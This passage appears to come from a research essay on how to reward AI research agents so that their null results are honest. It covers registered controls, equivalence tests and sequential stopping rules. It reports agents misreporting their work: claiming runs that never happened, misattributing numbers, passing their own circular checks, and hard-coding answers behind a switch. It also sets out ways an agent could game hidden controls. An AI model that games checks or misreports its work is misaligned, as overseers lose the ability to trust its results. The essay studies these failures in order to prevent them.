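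Equal credit can't correct this mistake and could encourage it. If an agent gets as much credit for a null result as for a positive one, but less for an inconclusive study, it gains by presenting an inconclusive study as a clear "no". Balani and Panda's model made the same mistake when they asked it for the strongest positive case.

Null results in medicine often don't justify concluding that a treatment doesn't work. *Are potentially clinically meaningful benefits misinterpreted in cardiovascular randomized trials?* looked at 92 heart trials without a statistically significant result. In 41 of them, including 25 of the 35 smaller trials, the confidence interval included a risk reduction of 25% or more, so the trial could not rule out a substantial benefit. Whether a null result deserves equal credit therefore depends on what the study could have detected.

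### Rigour and novelty

Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues also had two Gemini models rate 202 agent studies and matched human preprints on a 10-point scale, with authorship hidden. The agents' studies scored about two points higher on rigour and on how well their claims matched their evidence, but 0.39 points lower on novelty and 0.30 lower on significance.

The agents' advantage is weaker evidence than it looks. It came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured procedure for replicating studies, and papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones. The two raters also read only the text. When the researchers tested 21 text-only judges on papers with scrambled words, all of them failed a simple sanity check.

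The difference in novelty was much larger in continual learning, the study of how to teach a model new things without making it forget old ones. The researchers compared 125 agent studies on this subject with 166 human papers that leading conferences had accepted:

| Share of papers that | Agents | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem setting | 20% | 90% |
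| Proposed a fix that beat the strongest baseline | 11% | 76% |

Most of the agents' studies diagnosed a problem in a test set-up that the agents had built themselves, but did not try to solve it. People who favor rewarding results may blame this on equal credit, since an agent that gets as much credit for a diagnosis as for a solution has little reason to attempt the solution.

The comparison can't establish that, because conference reviewers favour new methods that beat the baseline and reject many papers without one. Some of the 76% therefore reflects which human papers got accepted. Equal credit also doesn't seem to make human research less original. Chambers and Tzavella describe an experiment in which 353 scientists rated Registered Reports as more rigorous than ordinary articles and about equally novel and creative. The agents may have been worse at having ideas, or too quick to copy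 one another. In controlled trials, agents that could see each other's scores converged on whichever approach was ahead early on.

### Claims of work that nobody did

Some false reports have little to do with whether the result is positive. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked nine frontier agents to write follow-ups to 15 scientific papers. Scientists chose the direction of each follow-up and set the conditions it had to meet. The agents could read these conditions, had no time limit and could return to their work up to five times. An AI judge, GPT-6 Astra, then checked each paper against the agent's code and logs.

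Of the 135 papers, 114 failed the integrity check. In 90 of them the paper did not match its code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and in 68 the paper claimed work that the agent had not done. Only two presented hard-coded numbers as computed results.

Lee and colleagues inspected 64 of the runs and found that in 58 the agent had too readily accepted its work as complete. For example, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but its launch script included them at only one. It then built its completion check from the same script, so the check reported that all 41 runs had finished, although four planned experiments had never started. Equal credit for null results would not have helped, because the omission did not depend on what those experiments would have shown. A list of expected runs, fixed before the work began,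 would have exposed it.

The task was not result-blind, because some conditions required a method to beat an earlier one. When GPT-5.6 Sol's method missed its targets, the agent wrote a paper that reported the shortfall. Lee and colleagues count this as a failure to go back and try again. They say they object to the agent's decision to stop, not to the negative finding, but an agent trained on their rubric would still get less reward for the honest report than for a success.

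All nine agents had the same tasks and the same conditions to meet, but they passed the integrity check at very different rates. GPT-6 Astra passed on 11 of 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on 6, Claude Opus 5.5 on 4, and the other six agents on none. The model and the software around it can therefore greatly affect honesty even when the incentives are the same.

The total of 114 depends on the judge. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers, and it passed twice as many as GPT-6 Astra had. They also labelled 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. This is still misreporting, but it may come from carelessness rather than invention. It is also harder to catch, because a program that only checks whether a number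 appears somewhere in the files accepts 87% to 95% of these misattributed numbers. The labelling covered only numbers, so it doesn't show how many of the 68 papers that claimed work that was never done were dishonest rather than careless.

### A trial that varies only the reward

None of these studies changed only the reward. Registered Reports also involve earlier review, heart trials changed in many ways around 2000, and the society of agents had no comparison group.

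A developer could run the missing trial by training 32 copies of one model and randomly assigning eight to each of four rewards:

- credit for positive results only, without audits
- credit for positive results only, with random audits and penalties
- equal credit for every completed study, without audits
- equal credit for every completed study, with the same audits and penalties

The experimenters would supply the hypotheses, so agents with equal credit could not choose riskier ones. They would assign agents to the two reward schemes at random, so that the more careful agents did not end up under one scheme, and count every report, so that null results did not disappear. The average reward per study should also be the same under both schemes, because otherwise its size might explain any difference. If 40% of honest studies come out positive, a study under equal credit should earn 40% of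 what a positive result earns when only positive results are rewarded.

Some datasets should contain a clear effect, some no effect, and some too little data to settle the question. The launch software would log every run in a place that the agent can't edit. The experimenters could then count each fault separately:

| Fault | How to detect it | Likely effect of equal credit alone |
|---|---|---|
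| False positive | The report claims an effect where none exists | Fewer |
| Unperformed work | The report describes a run that is not in the log | Little change |
| Misattributed number | The number belongs to another run in the log | Little change |
| Overstated null | The report rules out an effect when the data can't | No change, or more |
| Careless study | The agent runs fewer experiments than it needs to | Possibly more |

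These expectations follow from the earlier incentive model, in which equal credit removes the gain from a positive result but not the effort saved by skipping the work. Audits should make agents skip less work under either reward. If equal credit had the same effect without audits, the model would be missing something important.

Reports from the same trained copy are not independent, so the experimenters should average the results for each copy and compare those averages. If the averages for copies trained under the same reward have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, eight copies per reward give about an 80% chance of detecting a 15-point difference between two rewards.

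A cheaper trial would skip the training and tell agents how they earn credit. Torres (2026), in *No. 036*, an issue of a newsletter on AI in science, describes a suitable setting called MoltJournal, where agents earn the right to publish only by writing reviews that an editor judges adequate. A public log records every submission and decision. An experimenter could set up several copies of such a journal and, in half of them, give extra publishing credits for positive results. This would show how agents respond to incentives they read about, though training on the same incentives could have a different effect.

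## When does a null result deserve a reward?

Equal credit for null results can also reward carelessness. A sound experiment usually gives a null result when the hypothesis is false, but an experiment with too few runs, or with a bug that switches off the treatment, usually gives one even when the hypothesis is true. If both earn the same reward, the agent gains by doing the careless experiment, because it takes less work.

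### How much a null result tells us

Let π be the probability of the hypothesis before the experiment and w the power of the test, and let the false-positive rate be 5%. A null result then has probability 1 − w if the hypothesis is true and 0.95 if it is false. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the hypothesis after a null result is

π(1 − w) / [π(1 − w) + (1 − π) × 0.95].

With even odds beforehand (π = 0.5), this simplifies to (1 − w) / (1 − w + 0.95).

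| Power | Calculation | Probability of the hypothesis after a null |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.10 / 1.05 | 10% |
| 80% | 0.20 / 1.15 | 17% |
| 20% | 0.80 / 1.75 | 46% |
| 5% | 0.95 / 1.90 | 50% |

The last row describes a broken experiment, which reports an effect 5% of the time whether or not there is one, so readers learn nothing from its null result about whether the effect exists. *Conditional Equivalence Testing* (Campbell and Gustafson, 2017) cites a 1975 warning that there are "too many ways (including incompetence of the researcher)" to get a null result, which helps to explain why journals distrust null results.

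Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) give an example in *FIRE-Bench*, where they asked agents to rediscover published findings, including that GPT-3.5's medical recommendations varied with patients' demographics. One agent wrote five versions of each of 100 patient summaries, differing only in the stated race, and asked GPT-3.5 to predict costs and lengths of stay. Its code could read only 182 of the 500 answers. If those failures were random, a comparison of any two races had only about 13 patients with readable answers for both, and a test on 13 pairs detects a difference of half a standard deviation less than 40% of the time. The agent mentioned the small sample as a limitation but still concluded that GPT-3.5 did not favour any group. The runs date from August 2025, and current agents probably write better parsing code, but a less visible fault would leave the report looking just as tidy.

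### Quality tests in Registered Reports

Registered Reports address this problem with outcome-neutral tests. PCI Registered Reports, a free service that reviews such studies for many journals, asks authors to specify these tests before they know the results and to keep them independent of the main hypothesis. Its model example of a positive control is a 1993 study that used the Galileo spacecraft to look for signs of life on Earth. If the instruments had missed life here, their failure to find it on another planet would have been weak evidence that none existed there.

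The Association for Psychological Science's *Registered Reports at AMPPS* lists manipulation checks, which confirm that the treatment took effect, and the absence of floor and ceiling effects, which occur when scores are so low or so high that they have no room to change. Most of these tests have a direct equivalent in machine learning:

| Quality test | Version for a machine-learning experiment |
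|---|---|
| Positive control | Someone plants a known effect, and the agent's pipeline must recover it. |
| Manipulation check | Software inspects the training labels and confirms that smoothing changed them. |
| No floor or ceiling effect | The baseline scores well above chance and well below 100%. |
| Repeat of an established finding | The agent reproduces the baseline's published accuracy to within a registered margin. |
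| Adequate power | The agent runs enough random seeds to detect the smallest gain that would matter. |

Floor effects are a real risk for agents. Wang and colleagues' list of errors includes code that fails to extract a model's final answers, so accuracy is zero on every dataset. Any two methods would then tie, and a careless agent could report that the new one made no difference.

A null result in machine learning also needs a check that the baseline and the new method were tuned equally. If the agent tries 50 learning rates for the baseline and one for the new method, a useful method can look useless. The label-smoothing registration prevents this by giving both versions the same search.

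Journals differ in how much statistical power they require. BMC Biology's *Registered Reports* guidelines require at least 90% for every test, while Global Environmental Psychology's *Registered Reports* guidelines require 80%. PCI Registered Reports sets no minimum, but its reviewers can reject a plan they consider too weak.

A power calculation can also be too optimistic. In one of Campbell and Gustafson's examples, a study of 1,000 people has 90% power to detect a difference of 0.205 between two groups when the variance is 1. If the true difference is 0.123 and the variance is 1.25, the study would need 3,476 people to reach that power. With 1,000, its power is about 41%, so a null result leaves the hypothesis 38% probable instead of 10%. BMC Biology and PCI Registered Reports tell authors to use the lowest available or meaningful estimate of the effect, because published estimates tend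 to be too high.

PCI Registered Reports can reject a study after the results are in if it fails a crucial quality test, though only in severe cases. So result-blind publication doesn't guarantee credit for every null result, even for human researchers.

### Paying only when the control passes

A calculation shows why the condition matters. Suppose the reward is 1. Careful work reduces the agent's payoff by 0.3 and passes a planted control 80% of the time, while careless work reduces it by 0.05 and passes 20% of the time.

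| Reward rule | Careful work earns | Careless work earns |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for every completed study | 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 | 1 − 0.05 = 0.95 |
| Pay only if the control passes | 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 | 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.15 |

Careless work earns more reward than careful work under the first rule, but less under the second. The second rule doesn't bring back the incentive to produce positive findings, because the control is independent of the main result.

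The reward also has to be large enough to make careful work the better choice. Careful work raises the chance of payment by 0.6 and costs an extra 0.25, so the reward must exceed 0.25/0.6, or about 0.42. If a funder spreads a fixed budget over too many studies, the reward for each could fall below that level.

The calculation assumes that the agent gets one attempt. If it can repeat a study until the control passes, careless work takes five attempts on average, at a total cost of 0.25, and earns 0.75 after costs. Careful work takes 1.25 attempts on average, at a total cost of 0.375, and earns 0.625, so careless work again earns more. Careless work also earns more if the agent has a fixed computing budget and can run as many studies as the budget allows, because it earns 4 rewards per unit of cost, compared with 2.7 for careful work.

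The developer could allow one attempt per registration and limit the number of registrations, or it could require two independent controls. With two controls, careless work would pass 4% of the time and careful work 64%, so careless work would earn 0.8 rewards per unit of effort, compared with 2.1 for careful work. But a careful agent would receive no reward for more than a third of its studies.

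A second control also makes a null result more convincing. Suppose half of all studies are careful and the planted effect is as large as the one the study is looking for, so a study's chance of passing a control equals its power. With even prior odds, the hypothesis has a 34% chance of being true after a null result from an unchecked study, 25% if the study has passed one control, and 20% if it has passed two.

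An agent whose control fails should lose its reward but face no further penalty, because controls fail for careful agents too. A heavier penalty would give the agent a reason to hide the failure. Software should also grade the control before anyone sees the main result. Otherwise, the agent could declare the control a failure only when it disliked the finding.

### Ruling out an effect that would matter

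Passing a control shows that the experiment can detect an effect, but not how large an effect the main data rule out. To show that, the researcher has to name the smallest effect of interest, meaning the smallest that would matter in practice. An equivalence test then checks whether the data exclude effects at least that large in either direction. The standard version uses two one-sided tests, one for each direction. At the 5% level, this is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the range of effects too small to matter.

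Suppose a gain or loss of 0.5 percentage points is the smallest effect of interest for label smoothing. The 16 pairs of runs show an average gain of 0.1 points with a standard deviation of 0.5, so the standard error is 0.5/√16 = 0.125. The two test statistics are

(0.1 + 0.5) / 0.125 = 4.8 and (0.1 − 0.5) / 0.125 = −3.2.

The first test statistic is above the cutoff of 1.75 and the second is below −1.75, so the data rule out a difference of half a point. The 90% interval runs from −0.12 to 0.32. With only four pairs and the same average and standard deviation, it would run from −0.49 to 0.69, and a gain of half a point would still be possible. An ordinary significance test gives a null result in both cases, but only the larger sample justifies the claim that smoothing makes no meaningful difference.

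Campbell and Gustafson combine the two kinds of test in a procedure called conditional equivalence testing:

1. Calculate the ordinary confidence interval for the effect.
2. If it excludes zero, declare a positive result.
3. Otherwise, calculate the interval for the equivalence test.
4. If that interval lies inside the registered range, declare a negative result.
5. Otherwise, declare the result inconclusive.

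They propose this as a rule for publication. Reviewers approve the plan and check that the range is narrow enough, and the journal promises to publish the result if it is positive or negative. The journal normally doesn't publish inconclusive results, so that it doesn't become a "dumping ground" for failed studies. The range has to be in the registration, because a researcher who has seen a null result can always choose a range wide enough to count it as negative.

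The rule needs no minimum sample size, so a small study can earn the reward if it turns out to be conclusive. But a researcher can also miss the reward because bad luck made the results inconclusive. PCI Registered Reports, by contrast, never bases a decision on how conclusive the results are. The risk seems acceptable for an agent that can run more seeds. The rule is less fair where data are scarce, and an agent rewarded this way would avoid questions that have little data.

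Campbell and Gustafson also consider how a researcher might game the rule by registering 20 tiny studies of eight people each. If there is no true effect, the chance that at least one comes out positive is about 64%. They argue that this isn't worthwhile, because a single study of 160 people would have about a 98% chance of a publishable result.

That argument works for someone who wants at least one publication, but not for an agent paid per publication. Twenty studies with a 5% chance each yield one publication on average, slightly more than 0.98. Worse, nearly all of the tiny studies' publications would be false positives. Campbell and Gustafson suggest making each researcher's record of registered studies public, which would expose the pattern. A developer could also refuse to pay for any study, positive or null, that fails a control of the right size.

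### How an agent could game a control

The simplest way to game a control is to make it too easy to pass. The positive control in the label-smoothing registration, for example, is a three-point fall in accuracy. A study with only four pairs of runs would almost always detect a change that large but would detect a half-point gain only about 29% of the time, so it could pass the control and still miss the effect it was supposed to test.

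Agents often choose tests of this kind even when nothing rewards them for it. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used an AI judge to examine 800 agent runs on research tasks. The judge found circular validation or a similar shortcut, such as checking a method with a test it could not fail, in 69% of the runs. In a sample of 50 runs, the judge agreed with human experts on 92% of labels, so the exact percentage is uncertain, but the problem is clearly common.

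An agent can also recognise a control and treat it differently. In one of Fei and colleagues' runs, an agent asked to search for the best setting of a quantum error-correcting code submitted a program that returned a stored answer by default. The program ran the real search only if someone turned on a switch, which the grader never did. The agent explained this in the program's comments, so it may not have meant to deceive anyone. Code that can tell a control from the main experiment could pass the control in the same way, by returning a stored answer.

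A third method is to tune the control separately. An agent could try 50 learning rates until its pipeline recovers the planted effect, then run the main comparison with the default rate. The control result would be real, but it would come from a different pipeline than the null result.

Supporters of conditional rewards reply that someone other than the agent should set the controls and make the planted effect as small as the smallest effect of interest. The agent would submit one frozen program, which would run with the same settings on the real data and on several altered copies, and only the outsider would know which was which. Some copies should contain no effect, because a program that always reports an effect would pass every positive control.

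Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) show in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* how to make copies of a data table that contain either a planted signal of chosen strength or no effects at all. To plant a signal, they fit a regression that predicts the outcome from the other columns, then replace the real outcome with the prediction plus random noise. They adjust the noise to set how much of the outcome's variation the signal explains. To remove every effect, they shuffle each column separately.

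They gave OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.2, copies with signals of 0%, 1% and 10%, and asked it to rate its answer to a research question from 0 (strong no) to 100 (strong yes). On most of the 11 datasets, its ratings rose with the strength of the signal. They correctly fell on two datasets where the planted effect was in the opposite direction to the one the question asked about. The agent could therefore respond to planted effects, though the experiment did not reward it for doing so.

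The comparison with shuffled data also exposed a weak conclusion on a dataset about Californian schools. The agent's average rating was 55.8, a mild yes, but its ratings overlapped too much with those it gave to the shuffled data. Each comparison used 100 runs on the real data and 100 on shuffled data, which would require a lot of computation for anything slower than a short analysis.

Hidden controls for training experiments are harder to build. An outsider could change 50 of the 10,000 test predictions in one condition from wrong to right, which would raise its accuracy by exactly half a percentage point. But this tests only the analysis and would miss a bug in the training code. To test the whole pipeline, the outsider would need a change to the training that many earlier runs had shown to raise accuracy by the same amount, and the extra runs could double the cost of the study.

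An agent may also notice that a copy is artificial. Shuffling every column separately destroys the relationships between them, and it is easy to spot, for example, that height no longer predicts weight. Shuffling only the outcome would be less obvious. PCI Registered Reports accepts that some studies allow no control at all, and a strict rule requiring one would leave agents unrewarded for such work, however careful they were.

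### Evidence from research agents

Current agents often skip these precautions. Ding and colleagues' survey lists power analysis among the steps that these systems most often omit. In 82.5% of Fei and colleagues' runs, the agent identified a critical flaw in its own review and then reported its conclusion unchanged. Fei and colleagues argue that fixing flawed methods requires a check that the agent doesn't control.

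*Into the Unknown*, the study in which agents wrote follow-ups to scientific papers, describes a similar case. An agent had to reproduce baseline methods before comparing them with a new one, but its versions failed a required sanity check. After many more experiments, it settled for documenting the failure. This disclosure is honest and useful to readers, but under a conditional reward the comparison would earn nothing until the baselines worked.

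Agents can also mistake a failed run for a successful one. *Divergent strategies and convergent outcomes in autonomous materials discovery* (2026) describes a 65-hour pilot in which two agents tested the equipment for a larger study. The pilot exposed more than a dozen misleading success signals, such as a simulation exiting normally after a fatal input error. The researchers then made it a rule to judge a run's success by the files it produced.

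Two cases are encouraging. For *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (2026), a study of game-playing programs, agents wrote the analysis scripts, and every script had to run on positive and negative controls before it ran on the results. The study's checks, which also traced every reported number to its log file, caught a statistic that wrongly included some decisions. In *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (2026), agents that ran a physics experiment changed how they collected data but did not relax their criteria for accepting a result. Each is a single project, and neither had a comparison group without controls.

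AI judges can also help separate informative nulls from uninformative ones. Kanke asked three AI reviewers how the evidence from each experiment bore on its hypothesis, and counted the evidence as informative if at least two of them read it as for, against or mixed. Half of the sound experiments whose registered event did not happen were informative, mostly as evidence against the hypothesis, though smaller models' experiments more often left the question open. Rewarding every null would therefore have rewarded many uninformative experiments. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends that systems label such results inconclusive and state what further measurement would resolve them.

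Nobody has yet trained agents with a reward that depends on hidden controls, so the pass rates of 80% and 20% are only assumptions. A developer could measure the real rates by giving agents large and small computing budgets and planting effects of several sizes. *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026) includes a task that could serve as an easy additional test of care. It supplies an outdated dataset whose hash doesn't match and tests whether the agent notices and stops. The developer could then train some copies of a model by rewarding every completed study and others by rewarding only studies that pass the hidden controls, and compare how often each group's null results hold up in a larger experiment. That comparison should include some kinds of controls that the agents never saw in training, since an agent may learn to pass familiar controls without becoming more careful.

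## What does a fixed plan cost in missed findings?

Controls and registered decision rules keep agents from reporting effects that don't exist. Supporters of free search worry that agents will instead miss real effects because a plan was too strict, named the wrong measure or ended the experiment too early. Several experiments from late 2026 quantify this risk, although none tests a complete registered plan.

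### One added sentence

*Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (Liu, 2026) asked agents to look for a way to forecast simulated market returns. Each agent received a dataset with 700 months of returns and eight candidate predictors, and could write code and try different models. It then had to say whether its model would forecast later returns better than the average of past returns would. In 110 of the datasets, nothing predicted returns. In another 80, one predictor explained 1% of the variation in returns.

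The original instructions set no standard of evidence. Liu then added one sentence instructing the agents to claim success only if they would reject the hypothesis of no predictability at the 5% level, "taking into account every specification you evaluated".

| Agent | False positives, original instructions | False positives, sentence added | Signals detected, original instructions | Signals detected, sentence added |
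|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34% | 3% | 74% | 45% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% | 0% | 59% | 6% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 41% | 1% | 71% | 15% |

The sentence nearly eliminated false positives, but it also cost Opus about two-fifths of its detections, Terra four-fifths and Sol nine-tenths.

Whether the sentence is worth adding depends on how common real signals are. If one dataset in ten contains a signal, 1,000 searches by Opus would yield 74 real findings and 306 false ones under the original instructions. With the sentence added, they would yield 45 real findings and 27 false ones. If a missed signal does as much harm as a false claim, the sentence is worth adding when the share of datasets containing a signal is below about 52% for Opus, 42% for Terra, and 27% for Sol.

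Liu also ran a conventional test on the same data, using one regression for each of the eight predictors, one for the average return over the past year, and a Holm correction for nine tests. This is in effect a simple registered plan, since it runs the same analyses regardless of the data. It gave a false positive on 8% of the datasets without a signal and detected 56% of the signals.

Under the original instructions, all three agents detected more signals than the fixed test but made many more false claims. When Liu loosened the test to match each agent's false-positive rate, none of the agents had a clear advantage in detection, so there is no sign that free search found signals an equally permissive fixed test would have missed. However, the design favours the fixed test because every signal was a straight-line relationship with one of the predictors the test examined. Liu counted any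 claim of success on a dataset with a signal as a detection, even if the agent had picked the wrong predictor.

### Why Opus lost the least

With the added sentence, Opus came closest to the 5% standard. It detected 45% of the signals, compared with about 39% for an equally strict conventional test. Sol and Terra were much stricter than the sentence required and missed more signals as a result. Sol detected 6% and Terra 15%, while even a test with a 1% false-positive rate would detect about 25%. Sol and Terra may have been stricter than 1%, since neither made any false claims on the 80 datasets Liu used for this comparison.

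The sentence set a significance level but didn't name a test, so each agent had to decide how many analyses to correct for. Overcorrection could explain much of the loss. Over 700 months, a predictor of this strength has an average t-statistic (the estimate divided by its standard error) of about 2.7. A Bonferroni correction raises the cutoff to about 2.8 for nine tests, which leaves about a 45% chance of detection, and to about 3.8 for 300 tests, which leaves about 13%. In Gunsilius and colleagues' simulated trials, several agents typically corrected for more than 300 tests.

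A registration that named the test and the number of comparisons would have removed this guesswork. Many of the missed findings in Liu's experiment may therefore have come from giving agents a vague standard rather than from fixing the analysis in advance.

### Looking at the data more than once

An agent with a p-value of 0.08 after 16 pairs of training runs may add a few more pairs. If it keeps testing at the 5% level until a result is significant, its false-positive rate will exceed 5%. According to *Sequential Analysis*, a chapter of Lakens's online textbook, the rate rises to about 14% with five evenly spaced looks at the data, 37% with 100 and 53% with 1,000. Five looks inflate the rate less than five independent tests, which would give 23%, because each look includes the earlier data.

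Agents make this worse because they can take another look in seconds. At Meta, Daley and colleagues now audit their agent's sessions for proposals to extend an experiment after someone has seen its results. They let the agent look anywhere while debugging, but they want product teams to base launch decisions on experiments whose duration was fixed in advance.

A stopping rule can allow several looks at the data if the plan uses a stricter threshold at each look to keep the overall false-positive rate at 5%. Under the Pocock correction, an agent that plans two looks tests at the 2.94% level each time. Suppose an experiment with a single look needs 100 pairs of runs for 90% power. The two-look version needs up to 110 pairs, with the first look after 55. If the effect is as large as expected, the agent has a 59% chance of stopping at 55 pairs and will use about 78 on average. If there is no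 effect, it will use about 108 on average. Both designs have 90% power, so the two-look version sometimes needs more runs but doesn't miss more findings.

The timing of interim looks at the data can be flexible too. An alpha spending function specifies how much of the allowed false-positive rate a researcher may use by the time a given share of the data has arrived. If the researcher looks later than planned, they recalculate the significance level for that look. This works only if the decision to look doesn't depend on the results so far, which launch software could ensure by hiding the results between looks.

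### Tests that allow stopping at any time

Other tests stay valid however often the agent checks the results. *Propose, Don't Judge* (Qu, Chen and Wang, 2026) describes one that treats evidence as money in a betting game. The bettor starts with 1 unit and stakes part of its money on each new result. If there is no effect, the bets are fair at best, so the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. An agent can therefore stop and declare an effect as soon as the money reaches 20 units, with a false-positive rate of at most 5%.

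In the label-smoothing experiment, an agent could start with 1 unit of money and bet half of what it has on each pair that smoothing would win. A win multiplies its money by 1.5 and a loss halves it, so eight straight wins would bring it to 25.6. If smoothing adds half a point, it should win about 84% of pairs, and the money would reach 20 after about 14 pairs on average. The chance of reaching 20 within 16 pairs is about 79%, while the registered t-test has a 96% chance of detecting the effect. The bet loses some power because it ignores the size of each win, but any test that allows unlimited looks needs stronger evidence than a single test at the end.

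*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (2025) uses the same kind of evidence to combine the results of a series of experiments that agents design to refute one hypothesis.

The wait can be long when the data are noisy. Qu and colleagues used a betting test to judge investment factors, which are rules for ranking stocks, for example by recent returns. The test scored each factor only on returns from the days after an agent proposed it. The researchers compared this with a t-test that ran every day and accepted a factor at the first significant result. The figures below come from about ten years of Chinese share prices, with a language model proposing the factors.

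| | Betting test | Daily t-test |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted factors that proved too weak to be worth trading, per run | 11.7 | 37.4 |
| Good factors still in use at the end, as a share of proposals | 47% | 55% |

The betting test cut bad acceptances by more than two-thirds but ended with about 15% fewer good factors. When a simple script proposed the factors, the loss was much smaller (40% compared with 41%). The betting test took about 500 trading days, or roughly two years, to accept a good factor.

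The test also missed almost all momentum factors because it scored each factor on the next day's returns. Momentum, the tendency of rising stocks to keep rising, barely predicts the next day's returns in this market and pays only when investors hold the stocks for a month or longer. Across five runs with the script, the betting test accepted 6 momentum factors. A system that accepted everything held 892, which earned money on average before trading costs. A more lenient threshold would not have corrected the mistake of measuring returns over one day. Qu and colleagues conclude that the test should measure returns over the period for which investors will hold the stocks.

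### A threshold that rises with the search

Gençay (2026), in *Can a search hold its own bar?*, had agents search for trading strategies, with up to 100 attempts per search. In 37 searches, the threshold for reporting a strategy rose with the number tried and the spread of their scores, and 36 of these searches reported no discovery. All 16 searches without this threshold reported a strategy. No group's chosen strategies clearly made money on later data, so there is no sign that the threshold excluded real discoveries. But these were real markets, so nobody knows how many good strategies there were to find.

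A rule that ended the search once the threshold had stayed above the best score for several trials reached the same outcome after 8 or 9 trials instead of 100. But this kind of threshold can be gamed by adding a mediocre strategy, which narrows the spread of the scores and so lowers the threshold more than the extra trial raises it. Under Gençay's formula, adding an average strategy to 50 earlier ones lowers the threshold by about 0.7%. Gençay proposes either registering a minimum spread or never letting the threshold fall.

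### Changing the plan in the open

Lakens (2024), in *When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration*, gives five kinds of reason for departing from a plan. Each could arise in the label-smoothing experiment:

| Reason | Possible example |
|---|---|
| Unforeseen event | The computing cluster shuts down after 14 of the 16 pairs. |
| Error in the plan | The registered code measures accuracy on the wrong images. |
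| Missing information | The plan doesn't say what to do when two learning rates tie. |
| Violated assumption | One seed gives such an extreme difference that the t-test is unreliable. |
| Failed background hypothesis | The network is still improving after 200 passes, so accuracy at that point is a poor measure. |

Lakens judges a change to the plan by how it affects the severity of the test and the validity of the conclusion. A test is severe if it is likely to contradict a false prediction and support a true one. Some changes make a test more severe. *Preregistration and Transparency*, another chapter of Lakens's textbook, gives the example of excluding participants who were too drunk to respond sensibly when the plan failed to do so. A change that makes the test less severe can also be justified if the planned analysis would have led to an invalid conclusion. Researchers should report when,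 where and why they departed from the plan, and how this affected the test. *Best Laid Plans* (Willroth and Atherton, 2024) provides a template for such reports.

Rubin (2025) objects that changing the plan in response to the data raises the false-positive rate by an unknown amount, even when the change makes the conclusion more valid. That amount usually can't be measured for human researchers, but replaying an agent's choices on altered data could give an estimate.

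A plan can also include rules for changing it. In the label-smoothing plan, one rule could be that if training fails at the chosen learning rate, the agent moves both versions to the next lower rate. Under the study contracts of Waks and Glocker, any step outside these rules would become an amendment or an exploratory branch whose claims carry less weight. So far they have implemented only the part that deals with starting and repeating runs.

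Amendments are easiest to trust when the researcher hasn't seen the data. PsychArchives lets researchers file a new dated version of a preregistration before they see the data, and keeps the old one on record (*Update your preregistration*). Researchers report later changes as deviations. *Multi-Stage Registration* proposes documenting changes in dated stages throughout the study, because readers of an ordinary preregistration have to take the researcher's word for when and why a change happened. For an agent, a log of when it opened each file could show whether it made a change before seeing the data.

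*Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) describes a stopping rule that researchers added partway through a study. One run had repeatedly failed. Before the fifth attempt, the researchers wrote in an uneditable log that if it failed again, they would stop trying and count the result as missing data. It failed again, and they reported it as missing. They also labelled any unplanned breakdown of the results as exploratory.

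### Exploring on one part of the data

An agent can search freely on one part of the data, register what it finds, and test it on the rest. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* points out that researchers can register this split in advance and still report unexpected findings if they keep them separate from planned tests.

*Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how many true findings are lost when agents must confirm their candidates in a separate test. The agents looked for patterns in the behaviour of other AI models, such as how often a model draws orange cats when asked for a cat in a kitchen. Without a separate test, between 40% and 95% of the patterns they reported were false, depending on the method. When the agents spent half their queries exploring and half testing the candidates on fresh queries, the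 false share fell to around the 10% target, but they found 36% fewer true patterns on average.

If an agent would report 100 patterns without the split, 30 of them true, then with the split it would report about 19 true and 2 false. The loss comes partly from having fewer queries for exploration and partly from the stricter test, and the 36% figure doesn't separate the two.

Some of the loss may be avoidable. Madras and colleagues' own method, DISCO, uses betting to build up evidence on each hypothesis while the search continues. The agent chooses its next query using a rough band for the strength of the evidence for each hypothesis, without seeing the answers themselves. DISCO doesn't need the number of hypotheses to be fixed in advance, and it found more true patterns than the other methods with the same guarantee.

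Splitting a dataset causes the most missed findings when nobody can collect more data. For example, a study with 64 people per group and 80% power drops to about 50% power if the researcher uses half of the people to choose the hypothesis and the other half to test it.

An agent that can generate new data avoids this loss. Suppose Opus searched under Liu's original instructions and then tested each claim on new data, with a 5% false-positive rate and 80% power. If it always picked the right predictor, it would confirm about 59% of the signals and make false claims on 1.7% of the datasets without a signal. Both figures are better than the 45% and 3% it achieved with the added sentence.

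But detecting such a weak signal with 80% power would take about 610 months of new returns, or more than 50 years. Liu ran a test of this kind on 360 months that the agents had not seen, and it detected only 25% to 28% of the signals. In the label-smoothing experiment, by contrast, getting new data would only require training more networks.

### Open-ended work

Nobody has measured how many real discoveries agents would miss under an enforced plan in open-ended research. Liu's agents had a single question and eight predictors to choose from, and nothing enforced the added sentence. Madras and colleagues' agents chose their own hypotheses, but the experiment tested a split of the queries, not a registered plan with amendments. Most real research also has no list of true findings that could be used to count the missed ones.

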